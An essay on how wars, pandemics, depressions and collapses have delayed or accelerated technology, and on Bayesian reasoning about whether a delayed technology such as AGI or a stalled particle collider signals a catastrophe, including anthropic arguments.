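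Before the Second World War, physicists knew how to use radar, which detects distant objects by bouncing radio waves off them, but their equipment for the highest frequencies was too crude for military use. In 1940 British scientists gave the Americans the cavity magnetron, a device that produced powerful microwaves. A laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology began work that November with about 20 scientists, was testing radar sets on the roof by January, and eventually employed nearly 4,000 people.

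The first atomic bomb was tested in July 1945, six and a half years after the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938. In the spring of 1942, the Americans had five possible methods of making the uranium or plutonium for it, and nobody knew which would work on a large scale. A peacetime funder would probably have tried the most promising first. The scientists in charge proposed building pilot plants for all five at once, and within about a year two had proved to be dead ends.

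The problem with penicillin was producing enough of it. American firms made about 10 million units a month in 1941 and nearly 650 billion in June 1945. Treating one patient took about a million units, so output went from enough for ten patients a month to enough for 650,000.

All three projects started from discoveries made in peacetime, and the war mainly shortened the time from invention to product. We can't say by how many years, because nobody knows when the products would have arrived without the war. Penicillin had gone undeveloped for about a decade after Fleming noticed it, so the gain there may have been large.

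These gains also drew researchers away from other work. By October 1941, two months before the United States entered the war, the agency's research had involved 78% of the country's top physicists and 52% of its top chemists. If engineers leave television for radar, radar arrives sooner but television is delayed. A historian who looks only at radar will then think the war sped up technology in general.

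The wartime money had lasting effects. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) compared patenting before and after the war for individual technologies in individual counties. Those that received the most wartime funding were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year by 1970 than those that received none, although the two groups had followed parallel trends before the war. American invention also shifted permanently towards electronics and communications. This is good evidence that the funded fields gained, but weaker evidence about total invention, because nobody can count the inventions that physicists would have made in the fields they left.

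### Vaccines and remote work in the pandemic

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and on 2 December Britain authorised a vaccine that had passed a large trial. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the fastest before it, took about four years in the 1960s. But researchers had been working on messenger-RNA vaccines for decades and had already studied related coronaviruses, so the eleven months from sequence to authorisation cover only the last part of the work. Governments also paid for production before they knew which vaccines would succeed, much as the Americans had built rival uranium plants.

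Remote work sped up even more. Jose Maria Barrero, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis estimated that by mid-2023 Americans were doing 28% of their paid workdays at home, about four times the share in 2019 and ten times the share in the mid-1990s. The share had therefore grown by a factor of about 2.5 in the quarter-century before the pandemic, and at that pace a fourfold rise would have taken more than 35 years. The jump required almost no new technology, since most office workers already had a laptop and a broadband connection. It happened because the pandemic forced firms to try remote work at the same time, and many then kept it.

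The pandemic also diverted effort. In a survey by Jian Gao and colleagues, scientists who were not working on Covid reported starting about a third fewer new projects in 2020 than in 2019. Gross and Sampat think the American government's Covid research was too narrow, because it concentrated on vaccines when the pandemic had raised dozens of other problems.

### The Great Depression

In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century*, the economic historian Alexander Field (2003) argues that the Depression of the 1930s sped up technological progress in the United States. The Depression was the worst slump of the industrial age, but a slump doesn't count as a catastrophe under the strict definition.

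Field measures progress by total factor productivity, the part of economic growth left over after allowing for extra workers and equipment:

productivity growth = output growth − 0.3 × capital growth − 0.7 × labour growth

These are the weights he uses in his later work on manufacturing. If output grows by 3% in a year while capital and labour each grow by 1%, productivity has grown by 2%. This leftover growth is only a rough measure of technology, because it also includes better organisation and any errors in the other figures.

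The result depends heavily on the years compared. In a slump, factories and workers stand idle, so measured productivity falls below what the available technology allows. John Kendrick, who compiled the figures Field uses, had found productivity growth of 1.6% a year between 1929 and 1937, less than in the 1920s. But unemployment was 3.2% in 1929 and 14.3% in 1937. Field ended his comparison in 1941, when unemployment had fallen to 9.9% and the government had done only 2.5% of its military spending for 1941 to 1945.

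| Period | Annual productivity growth, US private economy |
|---|---|
| 1919–1929 | 1.97% |
| 1929–1941 | 2.27% |
| 1941–1948 | 1.51% |

Output from the same labour and capital grew 2.27% a year between 1929 and 1941, or about 31% in total. Field told the History News Network that total output was almost 40% higher by the end of that period, though hours worked and private capital had barely increased. In *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*, Field (2026) gives three main causes: factories finished converting to electric power, governments built roads and bridges, and companies did more research. Industrial research jobs rose from 6,274 in 1927 to 10,918 in 1933, when much of the country was out of work, and to 27,777 in 1940.

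In *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) accept that there was growth but dispute that it was a record. They argue that Kendrick made too little allowance for workers becoming better educated, so some of the growth he attributed to technology came from schooling. They estimate growth of 1.86% a year for 1929–41, below their figures of 1.98% for 1948–60 and 2.21% for 1960–73. On either account, American technology advanced through the Depression at close to the pace of the post-war boom.

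### What the war did to factories

Field takes a much less favorable view of the war's effect on productivity. Productivity in American manufacturing rose by 3.05% a year between 1929 and 1941. In *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (2025), Field calculates that it fell by 1.40% a year between 1941 and 1948. His earlier paper, *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948* (2023), puts the fall during the war itself at 5.1% a year. If the pre-war trend would otherwise have continued, manufacturing productivity in 1948 was about ten years behind it. For the private economy as a whole, the same calculation with the figures in the table gives a loss of a little over two years.

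Wartime factories had some famous successes. In one ten-month period, shipyards halved the hours needed to build a Victory ship, a type of cargo vessel. But the war also forced manufacturers to stop making goods they understood and start making ones they didn't. What they learned about bombers and cargo ships was mostly useless once orders stopped in 1945. They also ran short of materials, especially after Japan took the territories that had supplied 97% of America's rubber.

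The wartime estimates are uncertain because nobody can be sure how much the factories produced. A B-29 bomber cost about three times as much as the older B-24. If it was worth three B-24s, the higher price reflects higher output, but if it was worth only two, part of the price was inflation. Sales to civilians might have shown what the bomber was worth, but the government was the only customer. Field therefore relies mainly on comparing 1941 with 1948, years when the country was making mostly peacetime goods, though the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced.

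### The Black Death

A plague that kills workers but leaves fields and tools intact makes labour scarce. The Black Death killed roughly 40% of Europe's people between 1347 and 1352, and in the short run it stopped much work. For example, Siena began a huge extension to its cathedral in 1339 and abandoned it after the plague arrived, though the builders had also made structural mistakes.

Some historians think the plague helped technology in the long run. English labourers' real wages roughly doubled over the following century, so employers had more reason to use less labour, just as American farmers had when wages rose in the 1940s. David Herlihy argued that the incentive to save labour encouraged the printing press, which replaced copyists, and larger ships, which needed fewer sailors for the same cargo.

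The timing makes it hard to prove that high wages after the plague led to labour-saving technology. Gutenberg was printing in about 1450, a century after the plague, and by then many other things had changed. Europeans had also developed mechanical clocks, spectacles and water-powered mills for finishing cloth while labour was still cheap, before the plague arrived in 1347. Many landowners responded to high wages by switching from grain to sheep, which needed fewer workers and no new technology.

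Comparisons between regions also count against a simple link. Egypt suffered comparable losses, but Stuart Borsch found that its irrigation system decayed because too few people were left to maintain it, and that wages fell. In much of eastern Europe, landlords eventually responded to scarce labour by tying peasants to the land. Expensive workers may encourage invention, but a smaller population also has fewer inventors and customers. Economic historians have no agreed way to tell which effect was larger, so any estimate of how many years the plague advanced or delayed technology would be a guess.

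### The western Roman Empire

In the western Roman Empire, people lost technologies they had used for centuries. The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins argues this in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005), largely from pottery, which survives well in the ground. Roman workshops produced good tableware in enormous quantities, and merchants carried it hundreds of miles to ordinary households. As imperial rule broke down in the fifth century, this trade shrank across the west and many people went back to cruder local pots.

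Britain lost the most technology. After Roman rule ended there in about 410, potters stopped using the wheel and didn't take up even a slow version again until around 700. Builders reused Roman bricks but made hardly any new ones until the twelfth century.

These losses can happen without anyone destroying the knowledge. A specialist potter needs customers within reach, safe roads to them and money they can pay with. When those disappear, the potter has to farm and has no reason to train an apprentice. Chris Wickham attributes much of the decline to the end of imperial taxation, which had moved grain and goods across the empire and given merchants' ships cargo to carry.

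Historians disagree about how sudden the decline was and how much of it to blame on the invasions. Joseph McConnell and colleagues (2018) measured lead in Greenland ice, much of which came from Roman silver smelting. Lead levels fell sharply during the great plagues of the second and third centuries and stayed low for more than 500 years, so one important industry was shrinking long before the western empire ended. Some historians object to treating the whole period as a decline. Watermills spread widely in early medieval Europe, and a survey of England in 1086 recorded nearly 6,000 mills.

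Technology kept advancing elsewhere. In the 530s, while potters in Britain were working without a wheel, builders in Constantinople, the capital of the surviving eastern empire, put up the dome of Hagia Sophia in about five years. The Chinese were printing from wooden blocks by the eighth century. The collapse set western Europe back for centuries, and the region recovered partly by learning from places that had not collapsed. For example, it acquired paper, a Chinese invention, through the Islamic world.

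### Tasmania

Tasmanians had no such neighbours. Rising seas cut the island off from Australia at the end of the last ice age, more than 10,000 years ago, and its people apparently had no outside contact until Europeans arrived. Over that time they probably lost bone tools, nets, warm clothing, barbed spears and boomerangs, according to the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004). He thinks the cause was the size of the population, and proposed a model in which people lose skills even though everyone learns as sensibly as possible:

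1. In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person.
2. Most fall short. The typical learner ends up below the expert by an amount α, which is larger for difficult skills.
3. Learners vary, by an amount β, so a lucky or inventive one may do better than the expert.
4. The best of the new generation becomes the expert whom the next one copies.

With N learners, the expected change in skill from one generation to the next is

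Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second grows with N because more learners give more chances for someone exceptional. Skill holds steady when the two terms cancel, which happens at a population of

N = e^(α/β − 0.577)

If α is seven times β, this is about 600 people. For a harder skill, with α nine times β, it is about 4,550. An isolated population of 4,000, roughly Henrich's figure for Tasmania, would keep improving at the easier skill and slowly lose the harder one. The textbook chapter *Demography* stresses this combination because it would explain why some Tasmanian skills decayed while others persisted.

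Evidence from other islands gives the model some support. In 2010, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd compared fishing tools in ten Pacific societies and found more kinds where there were more people, from 13 on Malekula, with about 1,100 inhabitants, to 71 in Hawaii, with about 275,000. But Mark Collard and colleagues found that among hunter-gatherers, the risk of going hungry in a harsh climate, not population size, predicted the variety of tools.

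Dwight Read, another anthropologist, objected that the Tasmanians' tools may have been adequate for the way they lived. If they used bone points to sew warm clothing, for example, they would have needed fewer as the climate grew milder. Archaeologists also have little direct evidence that some of the items on Henrich's list, such as boomerangs, were ever in Tasmania. The disappearance of bone tools between three and four thousand years ago is much better documented than its cause.

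Even if Henrich is right, the losses came from thousands of years of isolation, not from a sudden disaster. No large modern society is isolated like that.

### Decades or centuries

In industrial countries, disasters have caused short delays compared with the ordinary ones. The Second World War delayed British television by about seven years and, on Field's figures, American manufacturing by about ten. Countries have taken much longer, 45 years on average, to start using a new invention. Even West Germany and Japan, where many cities were in ruins in 1945, were producing more per person by the late 1950s than before the war. A fifty-year delay in an industrial technology is therefore longer than the delay that the largest war in history seems to have caused in the countries that fought it.

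A worse disaster could do more damage, and Rome's example suggests that it could do so by breaking up trade. Advanced computer chips need far more specialised suppliers than Roman bowls did, so their production might end sooner. After a global collapse, there would also be no undamaged region to learn from. But the survivors would have books and abandoned machines, and they would know, as the first inventors did not, that aircraft and computers were possible.

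Nobody can say from experience which of these would matter most, because no modern civilisation has collapsed worldwide, and a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it.

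## How much should a late arrival raise the probability of a catastrophe?

The world wars seem to have set industrial countries back by about ten years at most, so someone who hears that a technology is forty years late might suspect a worse disaster. How far to trust that suspicion depends on how likely the delay was without one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the calculation. It is simplest in odds:

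odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if catastrophe) / P(evidence if no catastrophe)

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe was 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, and a catastrophe would certainly have kept the technology from arriving. If the technology had a 50% chance of being absent without a catastrophe, its absence doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or 18%. If that chance was only 1%, the same delay raises the odds to 100 to 9, or 92%.

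### Two forecasters

Suppose two forecasters each give even odds that a technology will arrive within 20 years. Both use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. This rules out negative waits and leaves a long tail of late dates. One forecaster is confident and gives the logarithm a standard deviation of 0.3, so her 95% range runs from about 11 to 36 years. The other is unsure and uses 1.0, which gives a range of about 3 to 142 years.

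They agree that a catastrophe has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, and they assume that it would end the work for good. Sixty years later, someone tells them only that the technology doesn't exist. They can each work out the probability of a catastrophe as follows:

1. The chance of 60 years without a catastrophe is e^(−0.002 × 60), or 88.7%. Before hearing the news, both therefore gave an 11.3% chance of a catastrophe in that time.
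2. Sixty years is three times the median, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. That is 3.66 standard deviations above the median for the confident forecaster (1.10/0.3) and 1.10 for the unsure one. The chance that undisturbed work takes more than 60 years is therefore 0.0125% for her and 13.6% for him.
3. Multiplying by 88.7% gives the chance that the technology is absent and no catastrophe has happened.
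4. The chance that a catastrophe came before the technology is roughly 0.2% for each year the work was going on. On average the work lasts 21 years under her forecast and 26 under his, if it stops counting at 60. That gives 4.2% and 5.2%, or 4.1% and 5.0% after a small correction because a catastrophe can end the work only once.
5. Dividing the result of step 4 by the sum of steps 3 and 4 gives the probability that a catastrophe is to blame.

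| | Confident forecaster | Unsure forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Absent after 60 years, no catastrophe | 0.011% | 12.1% |
| Absent after 60 years, catastrophe | 4.1% | 5.0% |
| Probability of catastrophe, given absence | 99.7% | 29% |

Both did the arithmetic correctly. The confident forecaster had nearly ruled out a peaceful delay of forty years, so when the delay happened, a catastrophe was almost the only explanation left. Yudkowsky was in a similar position when he found it hard to imagine AGI arriving as late as 2120 in a peaceful world.

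A short delay should not convince even the confident forecaster that a catastrophe has occurred. If the technology is still absent after 30 years, ten years past her median, the same calculation puts the probability of a catastrophe at only about a third.

### When both can see that nothing happened

People who know that a technology is missing usually also know whether there has been a world war. In this case, both forecasters know that the technology is missing and that no catastrophe has occurred. Her forecast gave this outcome a 0.011% chance, and his gave it 12.1%. The evidence now favours his forecast over hers by about 1,090 to 1.

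Someone who was 99% sure that the confident forecast was the right one should now give it a probability of about 8%. The delay is better evidence that the forecast was too narrow than that a catastrophe occurred.

She should also have allowed for that possibility before she looked. If she had given a 10% chance to the unsure forecaster's wider range being correct, finding the technology absent would have raised her probability of catastrophe to 77% rather than 99.7%. She could be nearly certain only if she trusted the original range of dates almost completely, and the record of technological forecasts gives little reason to do so.

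### How common and how bad catastrophes are

The answer also depends on the assumed rate of 0.2% a year, or one catastrophe every 500 years on average. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) concludes that the annual risk of global catastrophe is higher. It relies on a version of the doomsday argument, which holds that if humanity had a long and populous future, people alive today would be improbably early among all the humans who ever live. Many philosophers reject this argument, so the table shows how the answer changes with other rates.

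| Annual chance of catastrophe | Confident forecaster | Unsure forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 77% | 0.4% |
| 0.02% | 97% | 4% |
| 0.2% | 99.7% | 29% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 74% |

The confident forecaster blames a catastrophe even if one happens only every 50,000 years. The unsure forecaster does so only if catastrophes are common.

The assumption that a catastrophe ends the work for good is more doubtful, since the Second World War did not. If each catastrophe instead stops the work for ten years, and it then resumes where it left off, a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year gives different results. The confident forecaster's probability that at least one has happened falls from 99.7% to about 60%. The unsure forecaster's falls to 14%, barely above the 11% he started with. A ten-year halt does little to explain a forty-year delay, so even for the confident forecaster a catastrophe is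 now only slightly more likely than a wrong forecast.

### Ten conditions for AGI by 2043

The same reasoning works with a real forecast as well as with the two invented ones. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders estimate the chance of transformative AGI, which they define as AI that can do nearly all valuable work for no more than a person would cost. They list ten things that must go right by 2043 and give each a probability that assumes the earlier ones have gone right.

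| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people do | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs under $25 for an hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Engineers invent cheap, good robots and build them in quantity | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% |
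| Delays caused by AI itself don't derail it | 90% |
| Wars don't derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten gives 0.4%. The first five, which are technical or industrial, come to

0.6 × 0.4 × 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46 ≈ 0.0106

or about 1.1%. War, pandemic and depression together come to 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 60%. If someone could guarantee that none of these three would interfere, the total would rise from 0.4% to only 0.7%. If someone could guarantee the five technical steps, it would rise to 38%.

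Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40% chance of derailment within twenty years works out at about 2.5% a year, more than ten times the rate in the example above. Their list also includes events that fall short of a catastrophe in the strict sense, such as a depression or a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that stopped the supply of advanced chips. Yet they still expect ordinary difficulties to account for nearly all of the delay.

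Suppose the 40% risk of a derailing war, pandemic or depression applied whether or not the technical work was on course. Someone who accepted the paper's estimates and learned in 2043 that transformative AGI didn't exist should then raise that probability by less than 0.2 percentage points. The increase is so small because they would already have been 99.6% sure that transformative AGI wouldn't exist by then.

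### The case against multiplying

The 0.4% total is much more open to dispute than the comparison between its parts. Multiplying the probabilities of so many steps risks repeating Silver's mistake about Donald Trump. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew of this danger, and argued in defence of their method that they had described the steps broadly enough to cover many routes to AGI and had used conditional probabilities. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, is much higher than it would be for a world in which AI was making little progress.

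A critic answered in the EA Forum discussion, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, that conditional probabilities don't solve the problem. He gave the example of adding five random numbers, each equally likely to be above or below its average. All five will be above average only about 3% of the time (1/2⁵), but their sum will be above average 50% of the time, because a high number can make up for a low one. Similarly, better algorithms could make up for a shortage of chips, and a war might make AGI harder to build by 2043 without making it impossible. He therefore thought Allyn-Feuer and Sanders should have added up the setbacks to see whether enough progress remained.

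This is a strong objection. The product correctly gives the probability that all ten conditions will hold, but AGI might arrive without some of them.

The two sides also disagreed about particular steps, including how quickly AGI could learn. The critic expected thousands of copies learning in parallel to shorten training a great deal. The reply was that self-driving AI had learned more slowly than human teenagers, because developers had to send out real cars and pay people to supervise them. If the algorithms for AGI arrived only in 2038, about four years would be left to teach it nearly every human job.

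The list also leaves out events that would speed up progress. Governments might race to build AGI, an investment boom might pay for far more research, or an expensive early AGI might make the discoveries needed for a cheap one. If each of these had an independent 5% chance of putting transformative AGI back on schedule, the chance that at least one would do so is about 14%, which alone is more than thirty times the original estimate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that it was reasonable to include such events and that doing so would give much higher numbers. They also granted that they might have tied the risk of war too closely to Taiwan's present share of chip production, which should matter less in a world that had built chip factories everywhere.

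Another participant in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* thought that critics had been too quick to call multiplying the probabilities of stages a fallacy. Their case rested on two examples, one of which, an estimate of whether cryonics would work, still can't be checked. The participant wanted to see whether the method gives worse answers than the alternatives across many forecasts, a comparison nobody seems to have made.

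The 2043 deadline is far off, so the estimate can't be scored yet, but forecasters have changed their minds repeatedly since 2023. According to *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, many experts grew sceptical of early dates during 2025, then in early 2026 suddenly began predicting that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, was imminent. The organisation thought AI's progress had been much steadier than opinion about it.

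The progress of AI programming and driverless taxis since 2023 is a reason to raise the probabilities of the first two conditions, but it is much weaker evidence about cheap robots. Even if the first condition were now certain, the total would rise only to 0.7%. A breakthrough in AI would make much difference only if it improved the odds of several conditions at once, which the critic argued it probably would.

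### Learning from failure so far

Researchers have been trying to build AGI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. In *Report on Semi-Informative Priors* (2021), Tom Davidson asks how much their failure so far should lower expectations of future success. He imagines someone who went into isolation when the field began and learned once a year how many people and computers were working on the problem and that AGI still didn't exist.

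The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with an unknown but constant chance of success. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases:

P(next trial succeeds) = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

After 64 years without AGI, from 1957 to 2020, the rule gives a 1/66 chance, or about 1.5%, of AGI in the next year. Davidson distrusts the rule because it ignores what is being forecast. Before the first trial it gives 1/2 for any project, even a ladder to the moon, so in 1956 it would have implied an even chance of AGI within a year.

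He therefore starts from a lower chance, chosen by looking at comparable efforts, and then lets the failures reduce it. If the chance in the first year is 1 in *N*, and *n* years have passed without success, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule corresponds to *N* = 2. It gives a 94% chance of success within 16 years at the start (16/17) and about 20% after 64 failures (16/81). With *N* = 300, the chance starts at 5.1% (16/315) and falls only to 4.2% (16/379). Decades of failure should therefore greatly lower the forecast of someone who expected quick success, but barely change the forecast of someone who expected a hard problem.

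Davidson chose a starting probability by comparing AGI with four kinds of achievement. He gave most weight to the ambitious goals of well-funded scientific fields, which are often achieved within decades, and concluded that AGI had at least a 5% chance of being developed in the field's first 50 years. Comparing AGI with technologies that transform society lowered the estimate, because he counted only two in ten thousand years, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. He gave less weight to other exciting technologies now in development, and least to famous mathematical conjectures. His central estimate at this stage was 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Setting *N* = 300 gives the same figures.

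Davidson then adjusted for growing effort, since calendar years are a poor measure of trials if far more people are trying each year. In his preferred source, the number of AI researchers grew by 11% a year. Counting trials by researchers raised the estimate for 2036 to 8%, and counting them by computing power raised it to 15%. His overall estimates were 8% by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range of 5 to 35%. When he averaged the different approaches, he gave less weight to those that implied AGI would probably have arrived already. The same adjustment favoured the unsure forecaster once both forecasters could see that no catastrophe had occurred.

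Davidson found that the failure to build AGI by 2020 was a reason not to put the probability of AGI by 2036 much above 15%, but couldn't by itself justify going below 5%. These figures are for an imagined person who knows nothing about what AI systems can do, so anyone forecasting in 2026 should start from them and then adjust, probably by a lot, for what the systems can do. Davidson stresses that the choice of comparisons is subjective, but the method lets forecasters learn from a delay without including a catastrophe in the calculation.

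### A collider that failed

A stranger proposal is that a machine's repeated failures may be a sign that it is dangerous. If a machine would kill everyone as soon as it worked, survivors would only ever have seen it fail. This argument relies on an *observer selection effect*, a bias that arises here because only survivors can observe the outcome.

People made this argument about the Large Hadron Collider, the machine in which CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, smashes protons together. Some members of the public feared that it would create a black hole or a *strangelet*, a hypothetical kind of matter that might convert everything it touched. In September 2008, days after the collider started up, an electrical fault damaged the magnets. Banerjee's *The post LHC universe?* notes that CERN put off operation until the following spring, and that jokes soon appeared online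 that humanity was alive only because the machine had broken.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many?*, thought one breakdown far too few to support this, but asked whether any number would be enough. A commenter named Z. M. Davis supplied a calculation. He set the prior odds that the collider would destroy the world at a billion to one against. If it would, then everyone still alive to look must see a failure, so he gave a failure a probability of 1. If the collider was harmless, he gave it a one-in-five chance of failing for ordinary reasons. Each failure then multiplies the odds of danger by five:

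5¹² ≈ 244 million, and 5¹³ ≈ 1.22 billion

After twelve failures, danger is still less likely than not. The thirteenth takes it just past even odds.

The number of failures needed depends on both how often delicate equipment normally fails and the prior odds of a catastrophe. It takes 30 failures if the equipment fails half the time, and twelve if the prior odds are 50 million to one against. *These are not the probabilities you are looking for*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, gives those odds as the official figure for a strangelet but argues that such figures are the wrong ones to use. If there is one chance in a million that an official calculation is badly wrong, that chance matters more than the tiny risk the calculation gives when it is right.

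### Does a failure count as evidence?

Two other commenters, simon2 and Benya Fallenstein, argued that no number of failures would be evidence of danger. They reasoned that a magnet accident is as likely in a dangerous collider as in a harmless one, so seeing an accident shouldn't change the odds that the collider is dangerous.

In a simplified example, the collider is dangerous in 100 of a thousand possible worlds. It fails in a fifth of the dangerous worlds and a fifth of the safe ones.

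| | Collider fails | Collider works |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (100 worlds) | 20 survive | 80 destroyed |
| Harmless (900 worlds) | 180 survive | 720 survive |

Among the 200 worlds where the collider fails, 20 have a dangerous one, which is 10%, the same share as at the start. Davis was right that, among surviving worlds, a failure multiplies the odds that the collider is dangerous by five. But only 20 of the 920 surviving worlds have a dangerous collider, so survival alone lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 2%, and the failure raises it back to 10%. Davis applied the increase without the earlier reduction.

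Yudkowsky replied that he didn't accept the reduction. He was using self-sampling, an approach associated with Bostrom in which people reason as if they were chosen at random from all the observers in their universe. Suppose the universe is large enough to contain many copies of Earth, and the laws of physics make colliders dangerous on all of them or on none. Some copies survive either way. If colliders are dangerous, a collider has failed on every surviving copy, but if they are harmless, one has failed on only a fifth of them. On this view a failure favours danger by five to one, because a universe with few survivors starts out no less probable than one with many.

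Under the rival principle, self-indication, a universe is more probable in proportion to the number of observers it contains. This restores the reduction, and so the conclusion that failures are no evidence. When simon2 asked Yudkowsky whether he had reached his view by Bostrom's approach, Yudkowsky said he more or less had, using self-sampling without self-indication. He added, "I know it's wrong but I don't have any better approach to take." simon2 then asked why Yudkowsky rejected self-indication. He could recall only one argument against it from Bostrom, that it seemed unintuitive, and he thought that a very poor reason.

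Even self-sampling gives a factor of five only if the observers include nobody who lived before the collider. A dangerous universe has many people who lived before the collider and few survivors, so if both groups count, being a survivor is evidence of safety, which partly cancels the effect. Including more of the earlier generations brings the factor closer to one.

A later exchange, *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, raised another doubt. If survival is no evidence about whether the collider is dangerous, then by Bayes' rule a dangerous collider doesn't make survival any less likely. Someone who takes failures as a warning on this basis should therefore have no reason to heed it. One reply was that people need not use the same probabilities for reasoning about their own survival and for making decisions, but that makes the calculation much less interesting.

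To test intuitions about this, Yudkowsky asked whether it would make sense, after the collider had failed a hundred times, to keep it ready and fire it only after a nuclear terrorist attack or a global economic crash, so that survivors would always find themselves in worlds without such a disaster. A commenter named Yvain pointed out that this policy would only kill the people in the attacked world and would leave people in the other worlds no better off.

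### Other reasons for a run of failures

Failures also have more mundane explanations. James Miller suggested that the collider might have a design flaw that would stop it from ever working. Another commenter, Alejandro, thought a secret group of saboteurs was more likely than a world-destroying collider. Both explanations predict repeated failure just as well as the selection effect does.

If the chance of a fatal design flaw is one in a thousand, the flaw starts out a million times more likely than Davis's one-in-a-billion danger. Either would make every failure certain, so no number of failures changes that ratio, and the right response after thirteen would be to bring in better engineers.

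*Seq Rerun How Many LHC Failures Is Too Many* partly defends the original question. If people had worked hard enough on the technical and security problems to rule out bad engineering and sabotage, continued breakdowns would need another explanation. Bad engineering would also be a poor explanation if the collider ran perfectly at low energies but failed for an unrelated reason whenever operators approached the supposedly dangerous level. But even this would show only that something was preventing collisions at that level, not that the collisions would be fatal.

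The blog Practical Ethics put the chance that anything was going on beyond "recalcitrant hardware" at about two in a billion. CERN repaired the magnets and restarted the collider in November 2009. It began colliding protons at record energies in March 2010, and in July 2012 its physicists announced that they had found the Higgs boson, the particle they had most wanted to detect. The collider was late for ordinary reasons and the Earth survived, so our world is among the 720 in the table of a thousand worlds.

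### The anthropic shadow

A more careful version of the selection argument concerns natural disasters. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom used the term *anthropic shadow* for the idea that survivors will underestimate how often deadly disasters happen, because their own recent past can't include one that would have prevented them from existing.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) had already set out the idea with a toy model. Suppose a huge asteroid has a 50% chance of striking a planet in some period, and that life leading to intelligent observers survives a strike 10% of the time. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 escape and 50 survive a strike, so only 9% of the 550 planets with observers have a strike in their record. Observers who took that as the true rate would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, which is the paper's measure of what it calls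 anthropic overconfidence.

*How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* applies the same caution to particle colliders. The Earth's long survival doesn't by itself show that natural events capable of destroying it are rare, because any observers would find that their planet had survived. The paper therefore looks for a limit on the rate of such events that this bias doesn't affect.

Critics accept that the 550 planets are a biased sample, but argue that observers should count their own survival as evidence. Suppose the chance of a strike is either 50% or 5%, and our planet's record shows none. A clean record has a 50% chance in the first case and a 95% chance in the second, so it favours the lower rate by 1.9 to 1. Among planets with observers, those chances rise to 91% and 99.5%, so a clean record favours the lower rate by only 1.1 to 1. The shadow is this drop in the strength of the evidence.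 But a planet is also about 1.7 times as likely to have observers if the lower rate is correct. Counting that as evidence removes the shadow by bringing the ratio back to 1.9 to 1.

This is the same disagreement as in the collider case, and philosophers have not settled it. Disaster risk researchers can partly avoid it by studying events too small to kill everyone. Small asteroid strikes leave craters whether or not a larger one would have ended human history, and historians can examine how close governments came to nuclear war and why they stopped.

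The argument also came up for AI in the 2008 discussion, when someone asked whether the failure to build an AI more capable than people implied that building one would wipe out humanity. Carl Shulman answered, "No." A program that doesn't work because nobody knows how to write it would fail whether or not a working version was deadly, so its failure is no more evidence of danger than a broken magnet is.

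Selection can, however, change how often a catastrophe explains a delay. The two forecasters counted every catastrophe that would end the work, including those that would kill everyone. Suppose half of the catastrophes they counted would do so. If the technology is still missing after 60 years, anyone alive to notice can rule those out, which lowers the unsure forecaster's probability of catastrophe from 29% to about 17%.
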